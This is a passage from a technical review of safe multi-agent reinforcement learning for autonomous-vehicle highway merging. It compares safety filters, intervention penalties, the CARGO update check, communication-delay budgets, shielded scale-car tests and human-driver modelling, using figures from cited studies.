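An intervention penalty gives the policy a much stronger reason to change. If each veto costs one point, the average return in this state falls by 0.9. A proposal to speed up then has an advantage of −0.1, and a proposal to slow down has an advantage of 0.9. The update to the score of "slow down" is

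$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.9 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.1) = 0.09$$

The factors in each term are, in order, the probability of the proposal, the slope of its log probability, and its advantage. The policy now learns to slow down without help.

The penalty works only if the program stores the action the policy proposed. If it stores the substitute instead, every record in this example has "slow down" as its action, sometimes with the penalty and sometimes without it. Once the value function has adjusted, the updates from these two kinds of record average to zero again. Adding a penalty to Chen and colleagues' reward without changing which action they store would therefore achieve little here.

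Xu and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the size of the correction:

$$r \leftarrow r - \zeta\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a - a_{\text{nom}}|}{v_{\max}} + \frac{|\omega - \omega_{\text{nom}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *a* and ω are the acceleration and steering rate that the vehicle executes, and *a*_nom and ω_nom are the values that the policy output. The time step Δ*t* is 0.1 seconds, the weight ζ is 3, *v*_max is the speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, and δ_max is the largest steering angle, 35 degrees. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and the filter brakes at 6 instead, the penalty is 0.19. If the filter reduces the acceleration by 1 metre per second squared, the penalty is 0.02. The policy therefore receives a smaller penalty for moving part of the way towards an acceptable action, even if the filter still has to correct it.

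Penalizing the policy for vetoed actions also teaches it the supervisor's mistakes. For example, the merging supervisor sometimes vetoes a safe merge because it assumes other automated vehicles will repeat their last actions. Penalizing the policy for those vetoes would teach it to avoid safe merges.

### The early benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on the drone task in their 2023 benchmark. They tried storing the proposal, the proposal with a penalty, the substitute, or both the penalized proposal and the substitute. They tested each with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm.

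Storing the policy's proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unprotected learners. Storing the safety layer's substitute action helped when the layer projected actions, because a projected action stays close to what the policy chose. Storing the substitute hurt performance when the layer replaced actions, most clearly with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

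Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and storing substitute actions only with off-policy methods. Chen and colleagues' system goes against this advice by replacing actions and storing the substitutes while learning on-policy. Balancing a simulated drone is very different from merging, so the benchmark can't show how much this hurt the system's performance. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty could fail on other tasks if the policy finds a way to collect reward without doing the task properly.

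The replacement method picked a random safe action, which may have helped the policy learn. A random substitute is usually worse than the best safe action, so an unsafe proposal usually earns less reward than the best safe action would, even without a penalty. Projection moves many unsafe proposals to the same point at the edge of the safe range, so they all earn the same return. This could explain why projection did significantly worse than replacement when the program stored proposals without a penalty.

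### When relying on the filter costs nothing

A policy that keeps proposing vetoed actions does not necessarily drive worse while the filter is on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the learner attributes the outcome to the proposed action.

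A perfect filter changes every unsafe action to a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. Such a filter provably does not reduce performance in the long run. The learner can still use the best safe policy, because the filter never interferes with it, and no other policy can do better under the filter, because the vehicle only executes safe actions. A learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary fixed environment also converges in the filtered one.

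Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training on a standard set of simulated safety tasks, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

The merging supervisor does not meet the theorem's conditions because it vetoes some safe actions and approves some unsafe ones. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, but the supervisor's decision about one car depends on the other cars' policies, which change during training. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem covers a policy only while its filter stays in place. In the two-option example, proposing "speed up" 90% of the time is optimal under supervision but would cause crashes without it.

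*FAITH* (2026) updates its policy using the actions the policy proposes and the returns the filtered system receives, with no safety term in the reward. A separate part of the system learns what is safe. It keeps old records of dangerous situations because the policy produces fewer new ones as it improves.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for competitive games and pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in use. The policies learn strategies that avoid needless overrides, even though the filter protects them whether or not they do. A policy can learn from an override when it leads to a worse result than another safe action would have, as in the example where idling was better than braking.

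### Does the policy still drive safely without its supervisor?

Chen and colleagues found that policies trained with the supervisor learned faster at all three traffic densities. They attribute this to fewer episodes ending early, which is plausible. At 25 metres per second, a car starting at the beginning of the road needs almost 13 seconds to reach the merge lane. A crash elsewhere after five seconds ends the episode before that car has practised merging.

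The learning curves appear to measure the policy and the supervisor together. The supervisor prevents collisions from the first episode, and each collision carries a 200-point penalty, so the curves would be higher even if the policy learned nothing extra.

The study reports no test of the trained policy with its supervisor switched off. Running that policy alone for another 90 episodes in dense traffic would have shown whether it had learned to avoid collisions or had come to rely on the supervisor.

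The policy may have come to rely on the supervisor to some extent. It may have had little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and it had little experience of the dangerous states that the supervisor kept it out of. If the supervisor failed, the policy could put the car in one of those states without having learned how to recover.

Results with another filter are more encouraging. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trains a planner for a drifting car. Early in training, the filter heavily changes the planner's proposed path, and the car still strays far enough to end the episode. Later, the planner proposes smoother paths and the filter makes fewer corrections. However, the comparison covers only three training episodes, and fewer corrections don't show how the planner would drive without the filter.

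### The 2026 fine-tuning experiment

Xu and colleagues took the ten crash-prone policies from their filter comparison and trained each further, once on the roundabout and once on the intersection, which gave 20 runs per method. Each run used about 5.7 hours of simulated traffic. After training, they removed any filter and tested the policies for eight simulated minutes. Every method that used a filter also used the intervention penalty.

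| Method of further training | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, standard reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, barrier-based reward | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| Best one-step barrier | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Earlier backup barrier, fixed look-ahead | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

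Before this training, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre without a filter. Training with the Backup-Horizon CBF cut this by 95%, and most of the improvement came in the first 40 of 100 rounds. The number of vehicles reaching their exits per second also rose from 0.86 to 1.02, so the policies didn't become safer by standing still.

The policies also needed less help when the filter was on. It changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%, and a vehicle had to fall back on full braking about once every seven minutes instead of every 32 seconds.

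This is good evidence that training with a filter doesn't have to make a policy dependent on it. But Xu and colleagues did not test the filter without the penalty, so it's unclear which of the two made the policies drive more safely. The worked example suggests that the penalty matters a lot. Model predictive shielding did equally well with the same penalty, even though it replaces rejected actions with full braking, so the details of the filter seem to matter less for learning.

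The policies still need a filter on the road. A rate of 0.04 collisions per kilometre is one every 25 kilometres.

### Rewarding the policy for leaving room to stop

The barrier-based reward in the table uses the filter's safety condition without running the filter. It checks how much room the vehicles would have left after an emergency stop if they all carried out their proposed actions. It subtracts points when that room shrinks faster than the barrier condition allows:

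$$\mu = B(x_{k+1}) - (1-\lambda)\max(B(x_k),\,0)$$

Here *B* is the filter's backup value, and λ is 0.2. For example, if two cars would stop with 2.5 metres to spare now, the condition requires at least 2 metres at the next step. If their proposals would leave only 1 metre, μ is −1. Each car's penalty is then 0.36, which is the 1-metre shortfall divided by 2.8 metres, the most the gap between two cars can shrink in one step. This penalty cannot exceed 1 for other vehicles or for either lane boundary.

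An ordinary collision penalty applies only when the vehicles collide. This reward starts to fall while the cars can still stop, so the policy gets feedback much closer to the decision that caused the danger. If even an emergency stop would end in a collision, the reward keeps penalizing the policy until the vehicles are out of danger.

Xu and colleagues trained ten new policies with each of three safety rewards and tested them without a filter. The time-to-collision reward, a common rule, penalizes vehicles for closing in too fast or coming near a lane boundary.

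| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the training map, the one-step barrier reward was hardly better than the time-to-collision rule, so the improvement comes from looking ahead to a standstill. The safest policies drove more slowly during training, at 38 to 40% of the speed limit compared with 47 to 51% for the others. In tests on the training map, however, almost as many vehicles reached their exits under these policies as under those trained with the other rewards.

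The collision rate was about twelve times as high on the new map as on the training map, so this kind of learning depends heavily on familiar roads. The reward also can't protect the vehicles while they learn; they had 0.96 collisions per kilometre during further training. The reward makes the policy less dependent on a filter, whereas the efficiency-only reward for the headway shields makes the policy more dependent by leaving safety to the shield.

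### Correcting the update instead of the action

Another approach leaves the vehicle's actions alone and checks each change to the policy during training before accepting it. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses this method for highway merging with simulated human drivers. The finished policies run on the road without a supervisor. The vehicle always executes the action the policy proposes, so there is no substitute action to store.

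CARGO asks how much of the risk each vehicle could have avoided. During training, a learned model generates eight possible futures, each five steps long, for every action the vehicle could have taken. The system scores the danger in each future and averages the worst two, which gives the action's tail risk ρ. It then compares the action the vehicle took with a safer version of its current policy:

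$$\text{avoidable risk} = \max\left(0,\; \rho(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safer policy}}[\rho]\right)$$

The safer policy gives less weight to riskier actions. For example, suppose a policy speeds up or slows down with equal probability, and the tail risk is 2 for speeding up and 0 for slowing down. The safer version speeds up only 12% of the time, so its average risk is 0.24. A vehicle that speeds up is responsible for 1.76 units of avoidable risk, and one that slows down is responsible for none.

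At each time step, the system calculates this for the vehicle itself and for each vehicle it influences, adds up the results, and averages these totals over the episode. Lowering the risk to one car can't cancel out avoidable danger to another.

Each training update then goes through a check:

1. The system looks for a policy that earns more reward without differing too much from the current one.
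2. It estimates each vehicle's future safety cost under the new policy and accepts the policy if every estimate is below the limit with a margin to spare.
3. If an estimate is too high, it looks for a nearby policy that meets the limits and requires larger risk reductions from the vehicles with more responsibility.
4. If it can't find one, it relaxes those requirements in stages and then drops them. If that fails too, it keeps the old policy.

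Teng and colleagues tested CARGO on the same road layout as the 2021 study, with 300 episodes per traffic density. An episode was a success if every ramp car merged and no car crashed.

| Traffic | Crash rate, CARGO | Crash rate, best rival | Relative reduction | Success rate, CARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.00% | 2.33% | 14.16% | 88.00% |
| Medium | 2.67% | 5.67% | 52.91% | 50.67% |
| High | 4.67% | 10.67% | 56.23% | 31.00% |

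The 14% reduction in low traffic means six crashes instead of seven. In high traffic, CARGO had 14 crashes and the best rival had 32. A gap this large would happen by chance only about once in a hundred tries if the two were equally safe. CARGO's success rate there was 66% higher than the best rival's, but still only 31%. In almost two thirds of the episodes, nobody crashed but at least one ramp car failed to merge.

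The best rival in low and high traffic was Safe-MAA2C, Teng and colleagues' name for Chen and colleagues' method. Its crash rate of 10.67% in high traffic is hard to reconcile with the original result of no collisions in about 90 episodes, which would have a chance of about 1 in 25,000 at that rate. The later test used a wider range of starting speeds, 20 to 30 metres per second instead of 25 to 27, which may have made merging harder. Teng and colleagues also don't say how far ahead the supervisor looked or whether it was on during testing, so the crash rate may not reflect the original system's best performance.

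In high traffic, removing both CARGO's responsibility scores and its check on updates raised the crash rate from 4.67% to 14.33%. Keeping the check but giving every vehicle equal responsibility led to a crash rate of 6.67%. That difference from the full system could easily be chance, but average speed also fell from 21.97 to 13.90 metres per second. The check on updates seems to prevent most of the crashes, while the responsibility scores mainly keep it from slowing down vehicles that weren't causing the danger.

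CARGO does not guarantee safety on the road. Its limits apply to estimated average costs, and its policy crashed in 4.67% of 20-second episodes, which is far too often for real traffic. A runtime supervisor could still check the finished policy's actions, and the policy would not have learned to rely on it. Teng and colleagues did not test this combination.

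## Communication delay and human drivers outside the simulator

In the published tests of the priority supervisor, messages arrive instantly, every automated vehicle obeys, and human drivers follow the same models the supervisor uses to predict them, but none of these conditions holds on a real ramp.

### The roadside station's time budget

The roadside station that Chen and colleagues propose has to observe the traffic, collect every proposed action and send back approved ones within the 0.2 seconds between decisions. They expect this to work because the supervisor takes about 28 milliseconds with an eight-step look-ahead, but that figure doesn't include the time needed for sensing and radio communication.

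Other studies give an idea of the missing times. Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, report a delay of about 15 milliseconds over a 5G network at a German intersection. Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency*, cite field experiments in which roadside units typically delivered processed sensor data to vehicles within about 100 milliseconds. If 15 of those were radio delay, sensing and processing took about 85. The budget then looks like this:

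| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Roadside sensing and processing | 85 |
| Sending proposals to the station | 15 |
| Running the supervisor | 28 |
| Sending approved actions back | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

This fits with 57 milliseconds to spare, but the total exceeds 200 milliseconds if each message takes more than about 43. Real vehicle networks often have delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds because of congestion, handoffs and security checks (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*). The station could receive proposals while it processes its sensor data, which would raise the limit to about 86 milliseconds per message. At 200 milliseconds per message, even this version would take more than two decision steps.

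A car at 25 metres per second travels 5 metres in one 0.2-second step. Speeds hardly change in that time, so the station can correct for most of the movement if each measurement carries a timestamp, but it can't correct for a driver who starts braking just after the measurement. In the worst case, delay works like extra reaction time, so a following car needs another 2.5 metres of gap for every tenth of a second of delay. The 143 milliseconds in the table would add about 3.6 metres.

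### When a message is late or a car does not obey

Chen and colleagues do not specify what a vehicle should do if no answer arrives in time. It could carry out its own unchecked proposal, or it could brake, though a car may have just merged behind it.

When a message is missed, repeating the last approved action is probably the best simple option for a car that is keeping its lane. The supervisor has checked 1.6 seconds of that path and already assumes that vehicles it hasn't yet checked will repeat their last actions. But the check becomes less reliable with each missed message because the other vehicles keep changing their plans.

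A single lost message often does little harm. Suppose the supervisor replaces "speed up" with "slow down", but the message is lost and the car speeds up. If the car speeds up and slows down at 3 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples, it ends the step 12 centimetres too far forward and 1.2 metres per second too fast. After five lost messages in a row, it is 3 metres too far forward and 6 metres per second too fast. Losing a message that vetoes a lane change is more dangerous, because the car starts moving into a lane that may be occupied.

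Losing only some of the messages is also a problem. The station might approve a ramp car's merge because it has told a through-lane car to slow down. If the ramp car receives its message and the through-lane car doesn't, the merge goes ahead without the gap it needs. The station could avoid this by waiting for the through-lane car to confirm before it tells the ramp car to merge. That takes two more messages, which add 30 milliseconds on the good network and bring the total to 173 milliseconds.

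A car that does not follow its instructions because of a fault is effectively a human-driven vehicle. The station could take the car off the priority list and plan around it, but would first have to detect the deviation. After one step, the car may be only 12 centimetres from where it should be, which roadside sensors could easily miss. A deviation by a high-ranked car is the most harmful, because the supervisor has fitted every later car's action around its planned path.

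### Allowing for old information

A safety check can allow for delay by assuming the worst about what has happened since the last measurement. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) designed shields that remain safe under the worst case for a given delay, and tested them in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Cano Córdoba's later thesis describes tests with another car in which the delay increased in steps of half a second. The shields prevented every collision in these tests, but they stepped in earlier and for longer as the delay grew, even when the other car did nothing dangerous.

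Tabrizian and colleagues train the policy to cope with delay instead. Their merging car gets all its information about other vehicles from a roadside unit, up to 2 seconds late. The policy receives the old observation, its age, and the actions the car has taken since. A separate safety controller makes the car brake or stay in its lane when the gap to another vehicle falls below a minimum plus the distance needed to match that vehicle's speed.

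In 1,500 simulated merges per traffic density, the controller made a large difference:

| Traffic | Collisions without the controller | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8.18% | 0.40% |
| Medium | 14.84% | 0% |
| Dense | 2.40% | 0% |

However, the controller's formula uses the "current" gap and does not correct for old data. The paper does not make clear whether the controller received the delayed positions or the simulator's true ones. If it received the true ones, which a real car in this set-up would not have, the table overstates how well the controller would work.

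Tabrizian and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which moved each surrounding vehicle forward as if its speed had stayed constant. When this correction replaced the full delay information, 4.79% of merges in dense traffic ended in a collision. Timestamps may therefore be enough for delays of a fraction of a second, but not for delays of up to 2 seconds.

These tests delayed messages but did not drop any. *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV under Delays* (2024) trains a policy to tolerate both delay and loss in a simulated merging task, with loss rates from 10% to 90% and average delays from 10 to 90 milliseconds. A priority supervisor would need a similar test, because its approvals depend on several vehicles receiving their instructions.

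### A shield on small physical cars

Smith and colleagues tested a shield on physical cars one tenth of normal size. The cars had laser scanners, depth cameras and small onboard computers. They shared their states over Wi-Fi, with a measured delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The data could be older than that delay. The cars sent messages five times a second, so just before a new message arrived, the latest information about a neighbour could be more than 200 milliseconds old. The policy and shield ran ten times a second, so they often used the same message twice.

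During training in CARLA, the system's policy receives its neighbours' states late, either by a fixed number of steps or by a number that varies between zero and five. On the road, each car's barrier-function shield enlarges the safety margins around its neighbours' reported positions to allow for delay. The paper does not report how much larger these margins are, so it is hard to tell how much delay the shield can tolerate.

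Each car runs its own shield, so it never has to wait for a station to approve its actions. If a message arrives late, the car has older information but can still check its next action.

The cars drove on a three-lane miniature highway and a two-lane oval, with zero, one or two obstacles. The table adds up the collisions over all three obstacle settings:

| Version | Collisions, three-lane highway | Collisions, oval |
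|---|---|---|
| Shield and varying delays in training | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, no allowance for delay | 3 | 3 |
| Shield, no communication | 2 | 2 |
| No shield | 6 | 6 |

Both the shield and allowing for delay seem to help. The shielded cars with delay training were also faster than the unshielded cars in every setting, although the paper's text describes the unshielded cars as sometimes faster. On the three-lane highway with two obstacles, the shielded cars took 36.1 seconds and the unshielded cars took 38.0 with the same type of low-level controller.

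The zero counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the paper does not report how many runs each count covers. Each version that crashed also had the same number of collisions on both tracks at every obstacle setting, which would be surprising in separate physical trials.

The effect was larger in simulation. With a fixed delay of two steps, the version without a shield had 42 collisions, apparently over 50 test episodes, and the full system had 2, so the shield did not guarantee safety in practice. The shield intervened 11.4% of the time when cars shared their states and 18.7% when they did not, so slightly old information was still much better than none.

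None of the hardware tests involved a ramp, a priority order or a human driver. The tests support putting a delay-aware shield in each car, but they don't show that a roadside station could coordinate a merge in time.

### Human drivers who know that the lane ends

In the simulator that Chen and colleagues used, human drivers sometimes wait on the ramp because the lane-change model, MOBIL, does not account for the end of the lane. A driver with no slower car ahead may gain nothing by moving over, so the model keeps that driver on the ramp.

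The supervisor forecasts human drivers' movements with the same model that controls them in the simulator, which could be dangerous on a real road. Suppose a human driver on the ramp is slightly ahead of an automated car on the through lane, with 30 metres of ramp left. The model predicts that the driver will stay on the ramp, so the supervisor lets the automated car speed up and close the gap. In the simulator the driver does stay, and the decision looks safe. A real driver can see the lane ending and may well pull across. The policy also trained among simulated drivers, so it may have learned to drive as if ramp cars will wait.

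Better driver models would help, but the supervisor's settings might also have to change. Li and colleagues object that the supervisor avoids all collisions only with well-tuned settings, which may not carry over to new surroundings. For example, a look-ahead of seven to nine steps worked best when the forecasts of human drivers were almost perfect. With real drivers the forecast errors would grow faster, so the best look-ahead might be shorter, but a short look-ahead barely reduced collisions in dense traffic.

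There appears to be no published test of a priority-ordered supervisor among recorded or real human drivers. Several related studies use human data or human drivers in more limited ways:

- Xu and colleagues used recorded traffic from a roundabout, but replaced every human driver with an automated vehicle.
- Tabrizian and colleagues took traffic volumes and desired speeds from recordings of a US highway, then filled the road with simulated drivers.
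- Li and colleagues compared their system with a person who drove the merging car using the arrow keys on a keyboard. The surrounding traffic was still simulated.

Replaying recorded traffic around an automated car would not fully solve the problem, because a recorded driver can't react. If the automated car pulls in front, the recorded car may drive into it when a real driver would have braked. An easier first step would be to test only the forecasts. Researchers could run the supervisor's driver models on recorded merges and measure how far each predicted position is from the driver's actual position after 1.6 seconds. This would show how often real drivers do something the supervisor would have failed to predict.

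### Trials on public roads

No public-road trial of a priority-ordered supervisor appears to have been published, either. In the closest work, Klimke and colleagues used a roadside server to coordinate three automated cars in ordinary traffic at a T-junction in Ulm-Lehr, Germany. Cameras, radar and laser scanners observed the junction, and safety drivers sat in the cars.

The server sends each car a time window for entering or leaving the junction, rather than approving or vetoing each action. The car plans its own movements and checks whether it can meet the window safely. This makes a late message less serious, because the car doesn't need a new instruction every 0.2 seconds and can refuse one that no longer makes sense.

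Klimke and colleagues tested two planners. One is a learned policy that works out the time windows by running in a simulation on the server. The other searches for the best set of priorities between pairs of automated cars by predicting 15 seconds of traffic under each set. It runs five times a second and considers at most 100 sets, which keeps its planning time well below 200 milliseconds. This suggests that a roadside computer can compare several priority orders in real time, at least at a small junction.

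The planners also use more cautious assumptions about human drivers than the priority supervisor does. They allow for a human driver turning in any direction, and the search accepts only priorities that do not depend on what human drivers decide. This limits how much the cars can cooperate. In simulations where half the vehicles were automated, the planners changed the usual crossing order in only about a third of the scenarios.

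In the road trial, the cars made 5 runs under the normal traffic rules, 12 with the search and 20 with the learned planner. One car gave up its right of way so that the other two could cross together. Those two each saved about 7 seconds, and the car that yielded rarely lost more than 2 seconds.

The trial shows that this kind of coordination can work over a real network, but not that it is safe. Klimke and colleagues did not calculate safety metrics for the road runs because they had not yet tuned the cars to meet their time windows exactly. In the mixed-traffic simulations, two vehicles passed through the same spot less than a second apart in 26.7% of scenarios with the search, 19.6% with the learned planner and 18.5% without cooperation. The speed limits at the junction are 30 and 40 kilometres per hour, less than half the speed of the cars in the merging tests.

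Safety rules for commercial self-driving cars usually have to work without control over other vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives rules for what distance one car should keep and when it should brake. The rules are based on assumptions about what other drivers might reasonably do, so they need neither a roadside station nor a priority order.
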